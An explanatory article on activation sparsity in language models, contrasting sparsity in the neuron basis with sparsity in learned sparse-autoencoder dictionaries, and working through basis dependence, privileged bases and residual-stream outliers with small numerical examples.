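# Activation sparsity in the neuron basis and in a learned overcomplete dictionary

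## Activation vectors, neurons and what "sparse" means

For each input, a layer inside a neural network computes a list of numbers called its activation vector. Researchers call the layer's activity sparse when a few items account for nearly all of that vector. The items can be neurons, which are the individual entries of the vector, and most entries are then at or near zero. They can also be directions from a dictionary that contains more directions than the vector has entries. The vector is then close to a weighted sum of a few of those directions, even if hardly any of its entries are zero. Researchers usually learn the dictionary after the network is trained, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active units.

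Both kinds of sparsity matter to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, because researchers need parts they can inspect one at a time. Many came to see neurons as poorly suited to this and worked with dictionaries instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) disputed this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reporting that small groups of neurons served about as well as SAE units on the tasks they tried. Whether they are right depends partly on details that a phrase like "5% of units are active" leaves out, including which vector the units belong to.

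### Inside an MLP block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a running vector for each token. This vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which contains the neurons and processes each token separately.

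Let x be the vector that the MLP block reads from the residual stream, leaving aside a rescaling step. The plain version of the block works like this:

1. The block multiplies x by a matrix W_u, the up-projection, and gets a longer vector, typically with four times as many entries as the residual stream.
2. A nonlinear function changes each entry on its own, whatever the other entries are. The simplest choice, ReLU, keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero, so (3, −1, 4, −2) becomes (3, 0, 4, 0). The result, h, holds the MLP activations.
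3. A second matrix W_d, the down-projection, turns h into a vector of the original length, the MLP output.
4. The block adds the MLP output to the residual stream.

In one line, without the bias terms that many recent models omit:

MLP output = W_d max(0, W_u x)

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) rewrites this product as a sum over neurons. Each entry of h multiplies one fixed vector, a column of W_d, and the MLP output is the sum of these scaled columns. With h = (3, 0, 4, 0), two columns contribute to the output and the other two contribute nothing. The simplest reason to care about zeros in h is that each one leaves one fewer term to explain.

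Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that come out of an elementwise nonlinearity, and "unit" or "dimension" for everything else. By this definition, h has neurons, while the residual stream and the MLP output have only coordinates. The nonlinearity makes the axes of h a privileged basis, meaning that it treats them differently from other directions. In theory, nothing does this for the axes of the residual stream. Trained models depart somewhat from the theory, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute to the optimiser. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons of neurons with learned units used the MLP outputs to stand for neurons, and so tested the wrong vector.

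Most recent language models use a gated block, with a third matrix W_g:

MLP output = W_d((W_u x) * s(W_g x))

Here s is a nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately, and the star multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the three matrices by their usual names, the gate, up and down projections. The MLP activations h are now the products that W_d takes as input. Suppose that W_u x is again (3, −1, 4, −2) and that the gate values are (1, 2, 0, 0). Then h = (3, −2, 0, 0). The third neuron is inactive despite its large entry in W_u x, because its gate value is 0. The second neuron is active with a negative value, which could not happen in the plain ReLU block.

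Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several such gates. In SwiGLU, s is the Swish function z·σ(z), where σ is the logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model reached a held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for plain ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). To keep the parameter count equal after adding a third matrix, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048. Two models with equal parameter counts can therefore have quite different numbers of neurons, and the percentage of active neurons doesn't show this difference.

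### Measuring one vector

A basis is a set of directions such that every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates in that basis. For a layer with four neurons, the neuron basis consists of (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and h = (3, 0, 4, 0) is three times the first direction plus four times the third.

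Three measures of such a vector recur throughout the literature:

- L0 is the number of nonzero entries. For h it is 2.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute values: 3 + 4 = 7.
- L2 is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares: √(9 + 16) = 5.

The vector (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) also has length 5, like h, but its L0 is higher, at 4, and so is its L1, at 10. At a fixed length, L1 tends to be lower when the activity is concentrated in a few entries, so people who want sparse vectors often penalise L1 during training. By sparsity they usually mean a low L0, but L0 changes only in whole-number steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

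L0 also doesn't depend on the size of the nonzero entries, so an entry of 0.0001 counts as much as an entry of 4. The count is well defined for ReLU, which produces exact zeros, but Swish turns −1 into about −0.27 and outputs zero only when its input is zero. A strict L0 for a SwiGLU layer would therefore be close to the full number of neurons on nearly any input. Researchers avoid this problem by using a cutoff. For example, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) treats a neuron as active when its absolute value exceeds 10⁻⁴ on one task and 10⁻⁷ on another. There is no natural value for the cutoff, so a reported fraction of active neurons means little without it.

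### Few units per input, few inputs per unit

Everything so far concerns one input. Over many inputs, "sparse" can mean two things, and the names for them come from neuroscience. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) defines population sparsity as few neurons firing at a given moment, and lifetime sparsity as a neuron firing rarely over its lifetime. For an artificial network, put the inputs in rows and the units in columns, and write 1 where a unit is active:

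| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| Input B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| Input C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| Input D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| Input E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Active on | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | |

Population sparsity means that few units are active in a row, which is true of inputs A to D but not E. Lifetime sparsity means that few inputs activate the unit in a column, which is true of units 2 to 5 but not unit 1, which is active for every input. Input A activates only unit 1, so its row is sparse, but that unit can't distinguish A from B.

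An average does not show this difference. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* computes lifetime sparsity as the fraction of inputs on which a neuron is inactive, averaged over neurons. Averaging the fraction of inactive neurons over inputs must give the same number, because both methods count the empty cells in the same table and divide by the total number of cells (16 of 25 above). The two sparsities differ in how the active cells are distributed across rows and columns, so distinguishing them requires the spread as well as the mean.

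Neuroscientists often use a graded score instead of a count. The version due to Vinje and Gallant, as *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* states it, is

S = (1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

where r runs over n firing rates. S is 0 when all rates are equal and 1 when a single one is nonzero; for (3, 0, 4, 0) it is 0.68. Applied to a column it measures lifetime sparsity, and applied to a row, population sparsity. Averages of this score need not agree, and *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* describes the two as "surprisingly poorly correlated" for some coding schemes.

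The difference also appears in learned dictionaries. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies SAE units that are active on more than 10% of tokens, even though SAE training pushes each token's code to be sparse. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, imposed sparsity on the columns directly by keeping only the largest few percent of each hidden unit's activations across a batch of inputs and setting the rest to zero. Every unit then takes part in every batch, which guards against units that never switch on.

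Sparse weights differ from sparse activations in that they are missing connections between units, and the same connections are missing for every input. The brain has both kinds of sparsity. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021) reports that, on average, fewer than 2% of neocortical neurons fire for a given input, and that the density of local connections is often below 5%.

### Features, latents and the two claims

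Researchers who interpret networks want to know what the active units represent. They use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. The word is hard to define exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, which seemed too loose, and then only properties that humans understand, which would exclude anything a network discovers before we do. It tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

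A latent is one hidden unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), together with its direction in the dictionary. Many papers also call latents "features", but that term implies that the directions an SAE learns are the ones the network uses, which is still an open question.

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one property and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of polysemantic neurons: one in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron is active is not enough to identify which of its triggers is present. So even if only ten neurons are active, their activations are still ambiguous when each neuron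 has four possible triggers.

Superposition is the representation of more features than a space has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the feature directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up traces of others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. The reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and h is 0, just as it is when neither is present. Superposition can explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. If two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes,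 both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap.

There are, then, two claims to keep apart. "Few neurons are active" means that h itself has a small L0, given some cutoff. "Few dictionary latents are active" means that h is approximately a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions, which Bricken and colleagues write as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions and most of the f's are zero. The L0 in question is now that of the list of f's, which is normally much longer than h. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons mainly through a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and went as high as 131,072. Fifty active units would be about 10% of those neurons but only 1.2% of the 4,096 latents, so it helps to quote the number along with the percentage. The dictionary claim can also concern vectors that have no neurons,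 such as the residual stream.

Either claim, if true, would make a network easier to study. Bricken and colleagues point out that the space of possible activation vectors grows exponentially with the size of the model, so nobody can survey all of it. Researchers have to split it into parts that they can understand separately, and should then be able to trace a particular output to a handful of those parts. Neurons are already in the network, so using them requires no second round of training and adds none of the reconstruction error that, as Arora and colleagues stress, comes with any learned dictionary. Researchers use latents instead in the hope that each will have one meaning.

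Bricken and colleagues tried training networks with neurons sparse enough to be monosemantic, but the neurons remained polysemantic even when only one was active at a time. They explain this with a toy example in which four equally likely features, A to D, each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, however sparse the activity is. They concluded that the approach was not viable, so they fitted a dictionary to the network's activations after training, without changing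 the network.

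## Why a count of active units depends on the choice of axes

The L0 of an activation vector and the L0 of its dictionary code both count nonzero coordinates, and a vector has coordinates only relative to a choice of axes. Michael Jordan explains in a chapter on linear algebra in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) that the numbers representing a vector change when the basis does. With neurons, the choice of basis is easy to overlook because the software already stores the vector as a list of neuron activations.

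### Rotating one vector

Suppose that a layer with four neurons produces v = (2, 0, 0, 0). Let H be the 4×4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2, so that its rows are

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

Each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other three, so the rows form an orthonormal basis and multiplying by H is a rotation. The entries of Hv are the coordinates of v along the four rows. The first is ½(2 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 1, and the others are also 1, so Hv = (1, 1, 1, 1). The rotation raises L0 from 1 to 4 and L1 from 2 to 4, but leaves L2 at 2.

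By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of a vector's coordinates along any perpendicular axes of unit length add up to its squared length, so L2 stays the same. L1 can change. In n dimensions it can lie anywhere between the vector's length and √n times that length. For v this range is 2 to 4, and H moves L1 from one end of it to the other. Most vectors change less. The vector (3, 0, 4, 0) becomes (3.5, 3.5, −0.5, −0.5), which raises L0 from 2 to 4 but L1 only from 7 to 8.

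A rotation can also make a vector sparser. H is its own inverse, so it turns (1, 1, 1, 1) back into (2, 0, 0, 0). Any nonzero vector has an L0 of 1 in a basis with one axis along it. For example, (3, 4) has coordinates (5, 0) along the perpendicular axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Depending on the axes, the same nonzero vector can have any L0 from 1 to the number of dimensions.

If the axes need not be perpendicular, we can choose them so that several vectors each have an L0 of 1. For example, four vectors in four dimensions can serve as the axes if none is a weighted sum of the others. We can therefore learn much about the data from low counts in some basis only when there are more vectors than dimensions.

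### Two data sets with the same variance

Here are two ways to generate many vectors in four dimensions. The first uses four perpendicular hidden axes, and each vector has the value +2 or −2 along one of them, chosen at random, and 0 along the rest. The second, called isotropic Gaussian data, draws each coordinate independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both have variance 1 in every direction and a mean squared length of 4.

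| Data | Axes | Mean L0 | Mean L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active hidden axis | The hidden axes | 1 | 2 |
| One active hidden axis | Hidden axes rotated by H | 4 | 4 |
| One active hidden axis | Average over random rotations | 4 | 3.40 |
| Isotropic Gaussian | Any orthonormal axes | 4 | 3.19 |

The Gaussian data have only one row because any average over them is the same in every orthonormal basis. The probability density of a vector x is proportional to exp(−|x|²/2), which depends only on the length of x. A rotation preserves length, so it leaves the distribution unchanged. If entries count as active when their absolute value is above 0.1, about 92% are active whichever orthonormal axes we use, so isotropic Gaussian data are not sparse in any orthonormal basis.

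The first data set has an L0 of 1 along its hidden axes. No other orthonormal basis achieves this, except those that only reorder the axes or flip their signs, and a random rotation gives every vector four nonzero coordinates. Whether activations are sparse therefore depends on both their distribution and the choice of axes.

The effect is large in real networks too. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) fitted decision trees to activations from VGG16, an image classifier. Each branching point tests a weighted sum of the activations, and a penalty pushes many of the weights to zero. On the original activations, the number of nonzero weights changed smoothly with the strength of the penalty. The paper then multiplied the activations by a dense orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles as H does. Without a penalty, the new tree had the same error, because it can replace its weights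 w with Qw and compute the same sums. But Qw is usually dense even when w is sparse, and a wide range of penalties produced no sparsity. These are counts of weights rather than active units, but they depend on the axes for the same reason.

Some measures don't depend on the choice of axes because they use only distances. One is representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare brains with artificial networks. It measures whether two systems place the same pairs of stimuli close together or far apart. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared it with a measure that first splits each system's responses into sparse components. When the researchers rotated a representation, its similarity to the original stayed high on the distance-based measure but fell on the sparse one, and fell further with larger angles or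 more rotated planes. The distance-based measure can't detect whether responses line up with individual neurons, so a high score on it is no evidence that two systems are sparse in the same way.

### Searching for the best axes

Could we define sparsity without naming any axes? We could take the lowest mean L1 over all orthonormal bases, for instance, which is a property of the data alone. For the two data sets in the table, it is 2 and 3.19. (The axes must have a fixed length, since doubling the length of every axis would halve every coordinate.)

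This definition is sound and distinguishes the two data sets, but computing it requires searching for a good basis, and the search space is large. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 independent angles, which is 6 for four neurons and 130,816 for the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied. A search that stops at a mediocre basis overestimates the minimum, and there may be no way to detect the error.

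Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classical form of this problem. It treats the data as a linear mixture of independent hidden sources and looks for axes that separate them. A common method rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, then looks for the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian, for example by their kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance, can't find the hidden axes in the table because no direction has more variance than any other. ICA fails on Gaussian sources because, after rescaling, their distribution is the same in every direction and every rotation fits equally well.

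Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried a related search inside trained networks. They assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but that the features lie along directions other than the neurons. They were looking for sparse interactions between layers, meaning that each feature affects only a few in the next layer, which is a different target from sparse activations. Their method works as follows:

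1. It drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the others to equal variance.
2. It computes how sensitive the next layer is to each direction, using gradients on every input.
3. It rotates the axes to line up with the main patterns in those gradients and drops directions that have no effect on the next layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues state that this kind of rotation always gives the sparsest interactions for a single input, and they conjecture that it also does so for a whole data set. The rotation worked better than PCA on a small transformer trained to do modular addition and on a small image classifier. On the language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, the interactions remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

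The negative result has at least two possible explanations. The method may have missed a good basis, or none may exist because the models have more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues mentioned the second possibility at the outset but set it aside as more complex. If it is true, the search has to cover sets with more directions than a basis.

Even a perfect search would not answer the question about neurons, because the best basis may not be the neuron basis. Suppose that the hidden axes in the first data set are the rows of H. Every input then gives all four neurons a value of +1 or −1, so the L0 in the neuron basis is 4, although the minimum over all bases is 1. A low minimum shows only that some good set of axes exists, so it can't settle a claim about neurons in particular, such as that of Arora and colleagues.

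### Low rank needs no axes

The rank of a set of vectors is the largest number of them that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Jordan shows that if a vector is a weighted sum of others in one basis, it is a weighted sum of them with the same weights in every other basis. The rank therefore doesn't depend on the basis, unlike a count of active units.

Low rank is easy to confuse with sparsity, because both make it possible to describe each vector with a few numbers. But either can occur without the other:

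| Vectors | L0 of each | Rank | L0 after rotation by H | Rank after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0, 2) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3, 3), (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Low-rank data always have a low L0 in some basis, because r well-chosen axes are enough to represent every vector in data of rank r. But those r axes are the same for every vector. In the second row of the table, the rotated vectors all use only the first axis, so we can't distinguish the inputs by which axis is active. The vectors in the first row each use a different axis, and together they use all four. Researchers who want to break a network into parts hope for something like the first row, where different inputs activate different units.

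The number of nonzero entries in a matrix also depends on the basis, but its rank does not. An n×n weight matrix may have n² nonzero entries. If it has n distinct eigenvalues, Jordan shows that it becomes diagonal in the basis of its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. It then has at most n nonzero entries.

Chen and Rohe (2020), in *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, treat low rank and sparsity as two separate steps. They first use PCA to find a small number k of directions that capture most of the variance. They then rotate these directions among themselves until each involves only a few of the original variables, and set the small remaining entries to zero. The rotation alone does not change the explained variance, because the k directions still span the same space. Earlier methods assumed that the principal components themselves were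 nearly sparse, but Chen and Rohe assume only that some rotation of them is. They report that their method explained more variance than the alternatives at equal sparsity. They count the nonzero entries in each direction rather than the directions active on an input, but here too the rotation changes the sparsity without changing the rank.

### Smolensky's two descriptions

Interest in the choice of axes long predates sparse autoencoders. Jordan's chapter refers readers to Paul Smolensky's "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", in the second volume of Rumelhart and McClelland, for how a model's behaviour depends on the basis. Smolensky describes one network state in two ways. The neural description lists the activation of each unit. The conceptual description uses axes that point along patterns of activity, each standing for a concept, and lists how strongly each pattern is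 present. Converting between the two is a change of coordinates. If the pattern for some concept is (1, 1, 1, 1), then a state that contains only that concept has four active units in the neural description and one active item in the conceptual one.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), the units form a "distinguished basis" for the space of network states. A representation is local if each item has its own unit, and distributed if each item is a pattern over many units. Smolensky's example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Each letter position in its input has a separate pool of units, and a letter activates exactly one unit in the pool. Its output units stand for phonetic properties, and the vowel in "we" activates the units for front, tensed and high-frequency, among others. The letter adds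 1 to the count of active units, while the vowel adds at least 3. *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) restates the distinction in terms of axes. A representation is local when the vectors for individual items lie along the neuron axes.

In a purely linear network, neither description has a better claim than the other. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with two layers and no nonlinearity. For any rotation O,

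W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x

We can apply any rotation to the first layer's activations and undo it in the second layer without changing the network's output. Such a rotation could change the hidden layer's L0 from 1 to 4. The same holds for the simplest toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which a weight matrix W compresses the features and its transpose reads them out. The output depends on W only through the product WᵀW, which stays the same if we replace W with OW for any rotation O.

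A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately usually prevents a rotation of a layer's axes from being absorbed into the weights. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) describes this problem for a method that shrinks networks by rotating a layer so that a few axes carry most of what matters, then deleting the others. The rotation adds no computation if it can pass through the activation function and merge with the weights on either side. With an ordinary activation function it can't, so the inverse rotation has to stay in the network as an extra matrix.

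Brown and colleagues tested whether training could compensate for a rotation of the axes. In an image network with 92% accuracy, they applied a random rotation to a layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. They repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy dropped substantially, by about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The retrained layers could not undo the rotation, so the neuron axes mattered to the computation in this network. That doesn't mean the activations are sparse along those axes, but it is a reason to count active units along them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) relied on this reason in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they looked for properties of text that a classifier could detect from at most k neurons. They focused on MLP activations because they saw little reason to expect sparsity along the axes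 of the residual stream.

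## What makes a basis privileged

A basis is privileged when the architecture makes its directions special. Rotating a layer damaged the image network that Brown and colleagues tested, which suggests that its neuron axes are a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues contrast such a basis with the coordinates of a word embedding, the list of numbers that a model assigns to each word. The weights applied to the embedding can undo any invertible change of its coordinates, as in a purely linear network, so nothing makes the original coordinates special.

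The example suggests an exact test, which is to change a layer's axes and see whether adjusting the neighbouring weights can keep the network's function the same. If this works for every rotation, no set of perpendicular axes is privileged. The existing axes are privileged if it works only for trivial changes, such as reordering them.

### ReLU allows only reordering and rescaling

Take the plain MLP block, W_d ReLU(W_u x), and write z for W_u x. Replace W_u with AW_u and W_d with W_dA⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. The new output is W_dA⁻¹ReLU(Az). It equals the old one for all weights and inputs exactly when

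ReLU(Az) = A ReLU(z) for every z.

The Hadamard rotation H from the previous section fails this test. For z = (1, −1, 1, −1), the block should produce ReLU(z) = (1, 0, 1, 0). But Hz = (0, 2, 0, 0) has no negative entries, so ReLU doesn't change it, and undoing the rotation gives back z.

To find every A that passes, let a_ij be the entry of A in row i and column j, and let e_j be the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere.

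1. Set z = e_j. ReLU doesn't change e_j, so the condition becomes ReLU(Ae_j) = Ae_j. Since Ae_j is column j of A, no entry of A can be negative.
2. Set z = e_j − te_k, with k different from j and t above 0. ReLU removes the second term, so the right-hand side is again column j. In row i the condition is max(0, a_ij − ta_ik) = a_ij. If a_ij and a_ik were both positive, the left side would be smaller than the right. Each row of A therefore has at most one positive entry.
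3. An invertible matrix has no row or column of zeros. Each row must then have exactly one positive entry, and no two rows can have it in the same column.

So A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. All such matrices satisfy the condition, because max(0, cz) = c max(0, z) when c is positive. Only the pure reorderings preserve length. The compensating matrix must be A⁻¹, as setting z = e_j and z = −e_j for each j shows.

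Reordering a ReLU layer's neurons or rescaling them by positive factors never turns a zero activation into a nonzero one, so every equivalent version of the layer has the same L0. L1 can change, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation without changing the layer's output. This rescaling can also push an activation over a cutoff such as 0.1, so the number of activations above a cutoff depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

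### What stays free in gated blocks and the residual stream

In a gated block, h is the entry-by-entry product of u = W_u x and s(g), where g = W_g x. Each h_i is proportional to u_i, so we can multiply u_i by any nonzero number, even a negative one, and divide the matching column of W_d by it without changing the block's output. We can't rescale the input to a Swish gate this way, because Swish(cz) is a fixed multiple of Swish(z) only when c is 1. Mixing neurons also fails here. W_d could compensate for a new neuron that combined u_j and u_k only if s(g_j) and s(g_k) kept a fixed ratio on every input, but g_j and g_k can vary independently.

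The neuron basis of a gated block is therefore privileged, but the sign and size of each activation are conventions. The activations (3, −2, 0, 0) in one network could be (3, 200, 0, 0) in another that computes the same function. The length of the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is |h_i| times the length of the neuron's column in W_d, doesn't depend on the convention.

Like the word embedding, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Every block reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another. For any rotation R, we can replace each reading matrix W with WRᵀ and each writing matrix W with RW. The residual vector x then becomes Rx, and every block still receives the same input as before. The MLP writes its output in these same coordinates, so the output's basis isn't privileged either.

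The rescaling step before each block complicates this slightly. Dividing a vector by its root mean square favors no basis, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. But LayerNorm, a common version of the step, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. These scales can be merged into the next matrix after training, but during training each one belongs to a single coordinate, so they could give individual coordinates a special role.

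### Three meanings of "privileged"

The test above concerns only the architecture, so a proof can settle it without training or data. The term "privileged basis" is also often used for two other properties.

The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, can also privilege a basis. One can test for this by taking two networks that compute the same function, one in rotated coordinates, and training both on the same data. The two will still compute the same function afterwards if the optimiser treats all rotations alike. If their functions differ, the optimiser depends on the coordinates in which the software stores the weights.

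Finally, "privileged" sometimes means that features in a trained network line up with the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* instead calls a representation basis-aligned if each feature direction lies along a single axis, and partially basis-aligned if each involves only a few axes. Only measurements on the trained network can show whether its features are aligned.

Brown and colleagues' rotation experiment is evidence about the architecture, because they trained their network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which treats all rotations alike. The damage was worse in later layers and remained large when they rotated and froze only one layer at a time.

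They also tested whether training leads to the same axes each time. Because neurons can be in any order, they searched for the best one-to-one matching between the neurons of two networks with different random starting weights, then measured how well the matched neurons correlated. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the correlation. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. A privileged basis therefore doesn't determine what each neuron responds to.

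*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a network's architecture influences which directions its activations align with. Bird built activation functions that act along directions other than the neuron axes. In one small image autoencoder, a layer of 24 neurons had a tanh function acting along 48 such directions (too many for a basis in the strict sense). Bird then rotated a narrow cone through the space and counted how many activation vectors fell inside it at each angle. After training, the count peaked when the cone pointed along one of the 48 directions. These peaks were absent before training, and the activations did not cluster along the neuron axes.

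Bird trained with momentum gradient descent and left out normalisation and regularisation, so the activation function was the only deliberate source of special directions. No activation function before the layer he measured could have squeezed the vectors into this pattern directly. But the alignment was uneven. In some planes the cone contained about 90% of the data at its peak, and in many others it contained almost none. The networks were small and trained on simple images, so the results show that an activation function can cause alignment, but not how strongly it does so in a language model.

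### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. This is unexpected if the architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, because its coordinates should then look much alike. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues investigated why such large values lie along single axes. A feature pointing in a random direction contributes about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, so with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of size 60 would add less than 2 to a typical one.

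They measured the effect with kurtosis. For one token's vector, subtract the mean of the coordinates, divide by their standard deviation, raise the results to the fourth power and take the average. A few extreme values raise this number sharply. The reason to compare it with 3 is as follows:

1. If no axis is special, each feature should point in a random direction.
2. In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, up to a common scale.
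3. A sum of scaled normal variables is again normal, so the coordinates of the whole vector should look normal too.
4. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

An average kurtosis well above 3 over many tokens is a sign of a privileged basis. An average of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the kurtosis could also be 3 in a privileged basis if the strengths of the features were normally distributed.

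Kurtosis also doesn't measure how many units are active, so one vector can have both higher kurtosis and higher L0 than another. Suppose that one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 and the others are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The kurtosis is about 74, although no coordinate is zero. If instead 10% of the coordinates are drawn from that distribution and the rest are exactly zero, the kurtosis is only about 30.

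Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions, and the kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the activations reduced it to almost exactly 3. The same would happen with nearly any vector, so the rotation is a check on the measure but doesn't identify the cause of the high kurtosis.

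They then tested LayerNorm as a possible cause. They removed the mean subtraction and replaced the separate scale for each coordinate with a single shared one, which makes the operation identical in every orthonormal basis. The new model performed as well as the original, and its coordinates were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Limited numerical precision was another suggested cause. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help to keep large features in coordinates of their own. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model's activations and weights together. The loss rose on average, but by much less than it differs between training runs with different random seeds.

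Precision could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every block used the same rotation when it read from the residual stream and its inverse when it wrote back. In the "independent rotations" model, each read or write had its own rotation. Both models performed about as well as the original, which is further evidence against the precision hypothesis, under which working in several unrelated bases should hurt performance.

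In both models the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The researchers also looked at the vectors after the rotation, just before the MLP's up-projection. These were as heavy-tailed in the shared-rotation model as in the original, but the tails were small with independent rotations. So the outliers appear in the coordinates in which the blocks compute, and they become large only when many blocks use the same coordinates.

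### Adam and its alternatives

The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that trained the model. Adam divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 4. Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1) up to sign. If the axes are rotated so that one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0), and Adam moves only along that axis, which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Ordinary gradient descent moves along (0.6, 0.8) with either set of axes. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the cause only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination.

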